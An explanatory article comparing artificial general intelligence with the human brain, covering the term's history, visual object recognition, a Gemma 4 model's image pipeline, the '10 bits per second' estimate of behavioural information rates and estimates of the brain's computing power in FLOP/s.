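# Artificial general intelligence compared with the human brain's capacity to perceive and process data

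## What brains and AI models are, and what "general" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers dispute the exact standard, but most base it on human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a person in almost any kind of operation.

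Few AI researchers knew that paper, and the term was coined again a few years later. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell's paper, which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel disliked "strong AI", partly because philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "Narrow AI" is still used for a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures.

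Brains and AI models have few parts in common, but both take in a pattern of data, transform it in many stages and produce an action or an output. A cup on a table can illustrate these stages.

### A cup in the brain

Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, turn light from the cup into electrical signals, which neurons carry onward. A neuron gathers input from other cells and, when the total is high enough, fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs along the neuron's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

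*Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* points out that an object almost never produces the same pattern of light twice, even from one moment to the next, because the pattern changes with distance, viewing angle, lighting and background. The visual system has to identify a cup, for example, from these changing patterns.

Signals reach the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, about 40 to 60 milliseconds after the cup comes into view, according to measurements collected in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*. They arrive first at the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons form a map of the retina and respond best to simple features such as an edge at a particular tilt. In each later area, cells cover a larger part of the scene and respond to more complex features, according to *Evaluating Integration Strategies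 for Visuo-Haptic Object Recognition*. This route, the ventral stream, runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes activity there as depending on what the object is and much less on its position, size or background.

The brain recognises objects quickly. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used electrodes in patients' brains and found that the first responses to objects in the fusiform gyrus, a late part of the ventral stream, came at a median of 138 milliseconds. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* cites experiments in which people reported an animal in a photograph about 250 milliseconds after it appeared. Their eyes can start to move towards the right picture after 100 to 120 milliseconds. These eye movements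 are somewhat hard to explain with a simple relay from area to area, because they start before the typical fusiform neuron has responded, although the two figures come from different people doing different tasks.

Picking up the cup also uses a second route, the dorsal stream, which runs from V1 towards the top of the brain. One of its areas, the anterior intraparietal area, combines the cup's visible shape with stored knowledge of what it is. *Interactions between areas of the cortical grasping network* maps this area's connections using fibre tracing in monkeys and other non-human primates. In that map, the area exchanges signals with the ventral premotor cortex, which exchanges signals with the hand area of the motor cortex. From there, commands travel down the spinal cord to the muscles. The two streams also cooperate. *Interactions between dorsal and ventral streams for controlling skilled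 grasp* describes an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disturb one spot at a time. Disturbing a dorsal area spoiled every grasp, whereas disturbing a ventral area spoiled only grasps made from memory after a delay.

### How big a brain is

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) re-examines the 2009 study behind this figure, which examined the brains of four men and found a mean of 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide: 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The 86 billion figure is therefore usable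 as an order of magnitude, but any conclusion that depends on its second digit is suspect.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and notes that other sources give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, in at least one case without a citation. Divided among 86 billion neurons, the wider range comes to between 1,000 and 12,000 synapses per neuron.

The brain uses little power. The Queensland Brain Institute's *10 amazing facts about the brain* gives the common figure of 20 watts, while *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 15.

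### The same cup in a model

Artificial neural networks descend from an attempt to describe biological ones. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. The units in today's models are simpler than brain cells and do not fire spikes. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets these stored numbers, called parameters, and they shape everything the model produces.

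Companies rarely publish the design of their strongest models, but Google DeepMind has done so for a smaller family, in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In its 31-billion-parameter version, a photograph of the cup takes this path:

1. The photograph arrives as a grid of pixels, each of which is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Software resizes the grid and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so that one patch is 768 numbers.
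2. A vision encoder, a network of 27 layers with 550 million parameters, turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers. Layer by layer it revises each list in the light of the other patches.
3. The model pools the results in blocks of three by three patches. Each block becomes one image token, and a picture may use at most 1,120 of them.
4. The image tokens enter the language model together with the user's question, which another piece of software has already split into text tokens. In every layer each token's list of numbers takes in information from other tokens. (Five layers in six draw only on nearby tokens, which saves memory.)
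5. After the last layer the model gives a probability to each of the 262,000 entries in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "cup", adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

A token is the unit in which a model takes in and produces data, often a piece of a word or a patch of an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that patches suit language models because they turn a picture into a sequence, which is the form text already has.

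The model uses at most 1,120 tokens for an image, each covering 48 by 48 pixels, so any photograph larger than about 2.6 million pixels loses detail before the model processes it. This affects small print most. When the Gemma team cut the limit to 280 tokens, the model's score on questions about infographics fell from 92.0 to 82.8, while its score on MMMU Pro, a test of academic questions with pictures, fell only from 76.9 to 75.8.

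A model does not need a separate visual system either. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma has no vision encoder. It puts each patch of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication, and the language model does the rest of the processing. Gemma handles sound in much the same way, in slices of 40 milliseconds.

The model cannot pick up the cup by itself because it only outputs tokens. Some of these can form an instruction in a fixed format, such as a request to search for train tickets, which other software carries out. Engineers call this software the harness. It gives the model its inputs, stores its notes and performs its actions. To pick up the cup, it would have to control a robot arm.

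### Training, inference and size

An AI model is first trained and then run, and running the trained model is called inference. During training, a program gives the model sequences of text, code, images or sound, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, further training teaches the model to follow instructions. During inference, the parameters stay fixed, and a conversation changes only the model's input. Brains don't have separate training and inference phases, because synapses keep changing as the brain is used.

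The largest Gemma is small by current standards. *Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Its makers say that it trails the best closed models, whose sizes are mostly secret. The Gemma report's ranking of models leaves the space for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blank. A brain has far more than 2.8 trillion synapses, but a synapse is a living junction and a parameter is one stored number, so the ratio means little on its own.

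### Bits and FLOP/s

A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. More generally, learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. If all 262,000 entries in Gemma's vocabulary were equally likely, each new token would carry about 18 bits. In practice text is predictable, so tokens usually carry fewer. If the model gives "cup" a probability of one half and the next token is "cup", that token carries one bit.

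A computer usually stores a pixel in 24 bits, but most pixels in an image of a white cup closely resemble their neighbours and add very little information. An information rate, in bits per second, measures how fast a signal or an action reduces uncertainty, and it can be far lower than the rate at which raw data arrive.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures computing power. One operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s using 21 million watts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. The number of operations a language model needs is easy to estimate, because each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition per token. Kimi K3 therefore needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A brain does not work by multiplying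 such numbers, and the same paper calls giving it a figure in FLOP/s "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". People have still made estimates, which vary widely.

### Breadth and level

"General" describes how many kinds of task a system can do, not how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which could barely put a sentence together but were general because people could ask them about anything.

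Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from this that AGI arrived with language models. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests. In people, however, brain damage can take away language and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separable in the models. Even if he is right, his argument shows that the models can attempt many kinds of tasks, but not how well they do them, and most people use "AGI" to mean both breadth and a certain level of ability.

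Breadth also comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system, people included, is better at some problems than others. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed rating systems by performance and breadth, but it used only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this division was too crude and proposed five grades.

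By any of these schemes, the most capable general-purpose models of December 2026 are well past narrow AI. The same model can describe the cup, write software and work on research mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and separate major complexity classes. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

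Whether this amounts to AGI is disputed. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). One good reason for caution is reliability. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese analysis of the launch, reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The frontier models are best described as broad and uneven, superhuman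 at some things and of unknown ability at others.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Physiological calculations based on counts of receptors, spikes and synapses can put limits on how much data a brain takes in and how much computing a machine might need to match it, but they cannot show that a machine of that size would be intelligent. Researchers study sample efficiency by comparing how many words or hours of experience a person and a model each need to reach the same skill. When people and machines do the same task with the same pictures or puzzles, an experimenter can check whether they fail on the same items, but the result applies only to that task.

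Test batteries measure breadth by scoring a system on separate abilities and comparing each score with the human range. The resulting cognitive profile depends heavily on the human baseline, meaning which people took the test and under what conditions. Records of systems in use show how well they perform on work that nobody has simplified for them, but rarely include a fair comparison with people doing the same job. Forecasts of AGI extrapolate from one or more of these measures, and forecasters who agree on every measurement can still predict dates decades apart because they mean different things by "general".

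## How much information the senses take in and behaviour uses

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that one eye can take in more than a billion bits per second. It puts behavioural throughput, the information rate of what a person deliberately perceives or does in a task, at about 10 bits per second. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, made the estimates with his graduate student Jieyu Zheng after finding that nobody had established how fast information flows through the brain (The New York Times, 2024).

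### From the eye to the brain

The input calculation starts with the cones, the photoreceptors that people use in daylight. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts. When the same light falls on the cone repeatedly, the voltage varies by about 1 millivolt, so the cone can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. It can follow changes in the light up to about 20 times a second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem turns these facts into a maximum information rate, which is the bandwidth (20 hertz) multiplied by log₂ of the signal-to-noise ratio. (Strictly, it is one plus the ratio, which makes no difference here.) The theorem uses power, which grows with the square of the voltage, so the ratio is 100² and not 100:

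- One cone: 20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s
- The 6 million cones of one eye: 6,000,000 × 270 ≈ 1.6 billion bits/s

The retina compresses this signal before sending it on. Only its last layer, the ganglion cells, has fibres that reach the brain, about a million from each eye. Strong stimuli make these cells fire about 50 spikes a second on average. A spike can carry more than one bit because its exact timing matters. To find out how much it carries, researchers record a neuron's spikes, reconstruct the stimulus from them and calculate how much uncertainty the reconstruction removes. For many types of neuron the answer is 1 to 4 bits per spike, and Zheng and Meister use 2:

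- One optic nerve: 1,000,000 × 50 × 2 = 100 million bits/s

All these figures are capacities, meaning the most a channel can carry with ideal input. For the cones, the ideal input would be bright, fast-changing light with a different pattern falling on every cone. In ordinary scenes neighbouring cones receive much the same light, so the real intake is lower than 1.6 billion bits/s, perhaps much lower. The calculation also leaves out the other eye, the ears, the skin and the 100 million rods that work in dim light.

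### Ten bits per second

Measuring output is harder, because the answer depends on how finely an observer measures. Someone who records a scratch of the toe in microns will find far more information in it than someone who records it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister get round this by considering only tasks with a clear criterion of success. In typing, pressing a different key is a different action, but pressing the same key a millisecond later is not. The information in a second of behaviour is then

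I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If a typist copies a manuscript without mistakes, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so H(A|C) is zero and all the uncertainty in the text counts.

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, whereas a keystroke could carry 5 bits or more if a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits/s. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second a typist could produce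 any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, and log₂(1,000) is about 10. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or roughly 4 bits/s.

Finger speed might limit the typist, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits/s, and took only slightly longer to solve it. If hand speed were the main limit, solving the cube should have taken much longer than studying it.

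Speed cards puts more strain on memory. Competitors look through a shuffled deck of 52 cards and have to recall its order, starting five minutes after they first see the deck. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record for looking through the deck was 12.74 seconds, which works out to 17.7 bits/s.

Zheng and Meister's table also includes several higher rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
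|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The reading figure assumes that the eye takes in 7 to 9 letters in each fixation of 200 to 250 milliseconds, again at 1 bit per letter. The two figures for spoken language differ threefold mainly because the listening estimate uses Shannon's 1 bit per character, while the study of 17 languages removed less of the redundancy from speech, as the paper states.

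The object recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two of them. Picking two objects out of 1,000 familiar ones takes 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits/s. This task requires less memory and movement than the others, and its rate is among the highest. Some of the "10 bits/s" limit may therefore come from storing and reporting what people see rather than from seeing it.

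Some of the paper's arithmetic is also loose. For the video game Tetris, it assumes 36 possible placements for each piece and three or four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits/s, but it gives a figure of about 7. None of these problems changes the order of magnitude. "Ten bits per second" is best read as shorthand for a range from about 5 to 50 bits/s.

### A ratio of a hundred million

Zheng and Meister divide a rounded 10⁹ bits/s of input by 10 bits/s of behaviour to get a "sifting number" of 10⁸, which they think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio depends on the figures used. Comparing one optic nerve with the fastest object recognition gives a ratio of 2 million, which still needs explaining.

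Slow neurons cannot explain why human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits/s. A typical neuron in the cortex fires just a few spikes a second, but at 2 bits per spike it alone carries about that much information. Part of the explanation is that the early visual system works in parallel, with thousands of small modules each analysing its own patch of the scene, while decisions seem to happen one at a time. When two tasks compete, people have to wait before starting the second. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give a player an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between sensory input and behaviour would be smaller if people could have a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits/s each, and he called their inability to do so "a deep mystery".

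### Does the figure leave out most of what the brain does?

Zheng and Meister argue that many people's impression of seeing far more than 10 bits' worth of detail in a single glance is an illusion, which psychologists call subjective inflation. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the centre of gaze. The rest of the scene seems sharp because people can look at any part of it whenever they like. Guests at a dinner party who close their eyes and try to describe the table usually find they remember very little.

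Famous feats of visual memory fall in the same range. One artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits/s. These examples are good evidence of what people can report and remember, but weaker evidence of what they experience, because a person might briefly see more than they could describe, and a rate calculated from behaviour would leave out the rest.

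The brain may also store detail that never reaches awareness. Zheng and Meister test this idea on experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw edges up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. Learning this range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general statistics of natural scenes take similarly few bits to learn, because they are much the same in every part of the visual field.

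The kitten argument works well for such statistics, but it does not cover the countless particular things a person might absorb without noticing. Zheng and Meister say only that nobody has convincingly proposed how the brain would take those in. If they are right, a person who learned at 10 bits/s day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reaches a vastly larger total for a child's visual data because he counts the raw signal in the optic nerve.

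### Walking, posture and dance

The objection from movement is harder to dismiss. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. With those included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, however, he called the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* as an example of the resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

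Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, roughly estimates the information rate of body movement at 465 bits/s. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each one 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10. This wrongly treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely at each moment, like estimating a typist's information rate from the number of keys on the keyboard. A knee that is bending now, for example, will probably still be bending a tenth of a second later.

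A better method predates the dispute. In most laboratory studies of movement, people try to hit targets. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found 4.8 to 6.4 bits/s for people using a computer mouse in such a task. Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011), in *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, objected that pointing tasks measure only where a movement ends and ignore most of the body. They asked a professional dancer to perform sequences of her own choice and then repeat them as exactly as she could, while cameras tracked 37 markers on her body at 120 frames a second.

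Their calculation counts only movement that is surprising and repeatable. For each coordinate, a simple model predicts the next frame from the last two, so a limb that moves steadily in one direction adds nothing. The researchers compare the prediction errors from the two performances. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, each frame contributes −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.2 bits per frame, or 144 bits/s for a single coordinate. Random twitches are uncorrelated between performances and contribute nothing. After a correction for coordinates that move together, the totals ranged from 640 bits/s for a slow adagio to 1,653 bits/s for a sequence of large jumps.

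The correction was too weak. *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements* (Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues, 2013) used a better method of removing the overlap between linked parts such as the wrist and elbow, which typically cut the figures to between a quarter and a half of their earlier values. The estimate for a segment of adagio was about 160 bits/s. The measure is also sensitive to noise, and adding the equivalent of half a millimetre at the dancer's toe could halve the result.

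Even 160 bits/s is 16 times the rate of an expert typist, so Sauerbrei is right that 10 bits/s does not describe all controlled movement. However, the dance experiments did not measure his own examples, such as recovering from a trip. Part of what the dancer repeated also came from gravity and the mechanics of her limbs, which turn the same push into the same arc each time. A higher rate for movement would not resolve the original puzzle either, because the capacity of one eye's cones is still about a million times the uncorrected 1,653 bits/s.

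Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests that the two sets of numbers describe different levels of the same system. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn. For each turn, they must also position their fingers, grip the cube, adjust to how it feels and coordinate dozens of muscles. Practised routines, the spinal cord and the cerebellum handle much of this. Zheng and Meister's measure counts the choice of turn but not its execution. On this reading, 10 bits/s is the rate at which people choose goals, which makes the figure much less surprising.

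This is the most convincing answer so far, but Jiang points out that every estimate comes from people acting through their bodies, so the brain could form plans faster than any of the estimates show. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, doubts this and told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Brain implants cannot settle the question yet. One that turns attempted speech into text reached 62 words a minute, about half the speed of the expert typist, but its electrodes or decoding software could easily be slowing it down.

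### The same calculation for a model

Zheng and Meister apply their method to one artificial network, AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It extracted about 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits, a ratio of roughly 10⁵.

Models of 2026 take in larger pictures and produce text instead of a single label. At Gemma 4's limit of 1,120 image tokens, one image can hold 1,120 × 48 × 48 pixels × 24 bits, or about 62 million bits. (The maximum of 18 bits per token applies only to text.) The rate for video depends on how many frames the harness passes to the model. At full detail, one frame a second is 62 million bits/s, somewhat less than the rate for an optic nerve. Thirty frames a second would be 1.9 billion bits/s, slightly more than the rate for the cones of one eye, but the model would have to process 33,600 tokens for every second of video.

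Suppose the model is copying a handwritten page, as the typist did, and outputs 100 tokens a second, with an average of four characters per token. Each character again counts as 1 bit, so the model produces 100 × 4 × 1 = 400 bits/s, 40 times as much as the expert typist. At 18 bits per token, the maximum at this speed would be about 1,800 bits/s.

| | Person | Model at 1 frame/s and 100 tokens/s |
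|---|---|---|
| Input capacity | 1.6 billion bits/s (one eye) | 62 million bits/s |
| Output when copying text | 10 bits/s | 400 bits/s |
| Ratio of input to output | 160 million | 155,000 |

On these assumptions, the person discards about a thousand times more than the model, but most of the difference comes from the settings. With 30 frames a second and a slower computer producing 10 tokens a second, the model's ratio would rise to about 46 million without any change to its parameters. The same model can also serve many users at once. A thousand copies producing 400 bits/s each have the kind of parallel output that Meister is puzzled not to find in people, although the copies do not automatically share their results.

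The choice of task matters just as much. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At the same assumed speed, a model that writes 10,000 tokens to answer a yes-or-no question takes 100 seconds to deliver at most 1 bit, a rate of at most 0.01 bits/s. If a model produced random tokens, its output would have the highest possible entropy but would not depend on the input, so H(A|C) would equal H(A) and the information rate would be zero.

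### Speed and understanding

An information rate measures how many alternatives an answer rules out, regardless of how hard it is to find the right one. A fax machine sends a page faster than any typist without understanding it. The question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true has a one-bit answer, but mathematicians have failed to find it for generations.

Knowledge can lower the number of bits a text carries for its reader. English carries about 1 bit per character for a reader who can guess most of the next letters, and more for someone who knows the alphabet but not the language. Similarly, a better language model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next, so each word carries fewer bits for it. Jiang makes the related point that a few words can convey a great deal in conversation because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation.

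Zheng and Meister's figures do not support their prediction that machines will excel at every task people now perform. They base it on the continued doubling of computing power, and they call the debate over whether self-driving cars will match human drivers "quaint" because roads suit creatures that process 10 bits/s. But a driver has to find the right 10 bits among a billion every second, in traffic that may be unlike any seen before, and a computer with a thousand times the throughput can still choose the wrong ones.

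## How much computing power, memory and energy the brain needs

Researchers who need one figure for the brain's computing power often use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software.

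Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the brain, which is different from the minimum it would need or the number a brain performs. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer can study the steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to.

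### Counting spikes

The approach Carlsmith trusts most, which he calls the mechanistic method, adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate this with a single addition, which is one FLOP. He multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes each one receives per second and by the FLOP per spike:

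- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes/s × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike/s × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition omits. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one engineer sets aside 40 FLOP to imitate this.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its input until it reaches a threshold, which takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron to simulate. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. This again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so including this step only doubles the total. He thinks learning probably fits into the same range, but is much less sure.

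Carlsmith's firing rates are lower than the few spikes a second typically recorded in the cortex. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and energy also limits how often neurons can fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Some older estimates assumed 100 spikes a second. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 10¹⁸.

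The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations do compute for idle synapses. A program that updates every synapse once a millisecond makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second even if no neuron fires, and each update may take several FLOP.

### Three other ways to estimate it

The functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the investigation, describes a version based on the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use or numbers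 of cells and synapses, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its actual output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

Another version uses the visual cortex and a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories:

- The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about 10 images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
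- The network is worse than a person, so Carlsmith allows a hundred times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
- He assumes that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. The whole brain then comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He calls the factor of a hundred and the 1% "very made-up". With other plausible choices, the estimate ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, so it gives the spike count only weak support.

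The limit method is based on Landauer's principle in physics, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, so at body temperature the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. If each FLOP erases 8 bits, the limit is about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The multiplying circuits in today's chips erase far more bits per operation, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

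This would be a firm limit if the brain worked by ordinary FLOPs. It might instead perform some process that erases few bits but takes a digital computer many FLOPs to reproduce. In theory, even very complicated computations need hardly any erasures. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several experts were confident that the requirement is far lower.

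The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures this in traversed edges per second, a unit for how quickly a computer can follow links through a random network. Counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The supercomputers that AI Impacts examined performed nearly 600 FLOP/s for each link per second, so a brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nothing shows that the brain has this ratio, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether it does.

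Weighing all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These figures differ by a factor of a million because so little is known. The methods aren't fully independent, since the communication estimate uses the same counts of synapses and spikes as the mechanistic one. He also warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

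### How much one neuron computes

The spike count treats most neurons as fairly simple devices, but real neurons receive input on branches called dendrites, which can combine signals before they reach the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Poirazi and Mel, who found that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes an artificial network with at least two layers. One layer represents the dendrites and another the cell body.

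Later experiments showed that some dendrites can compute "exclusive or", which means responding when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. A single artificial unit that adds weighted inputs and applies a threshold can't do this, because if each input alone passes the threshold, both together do too. These dendrites can do it because their electrical pulses are largest when the stimulus is just strong enough to trigger them, and shrink when it is stronger.

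The evidence most often used to argue that the brain needs enormous computing power comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a deep network to imitate a detailed simulation of one large pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a requirement he considers unlikely.

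However, the network's size shows only that one method of imitating a neuron takes a lot of computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model designed to resemble a neuron, with memory that fades at different speeds. The model matched the firing of the same kind of simulated cell with a few thousand parameters, whereas the earlier type of network needed millions. If a computer uses each of 5,000 parameters for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, simulating one neuron takes 10⁷ FLOP/s, and simulating 10¹¹ neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

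Even that is probably too high, because about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with a few short dendrites. If only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons needed the full model, simulating them would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range.

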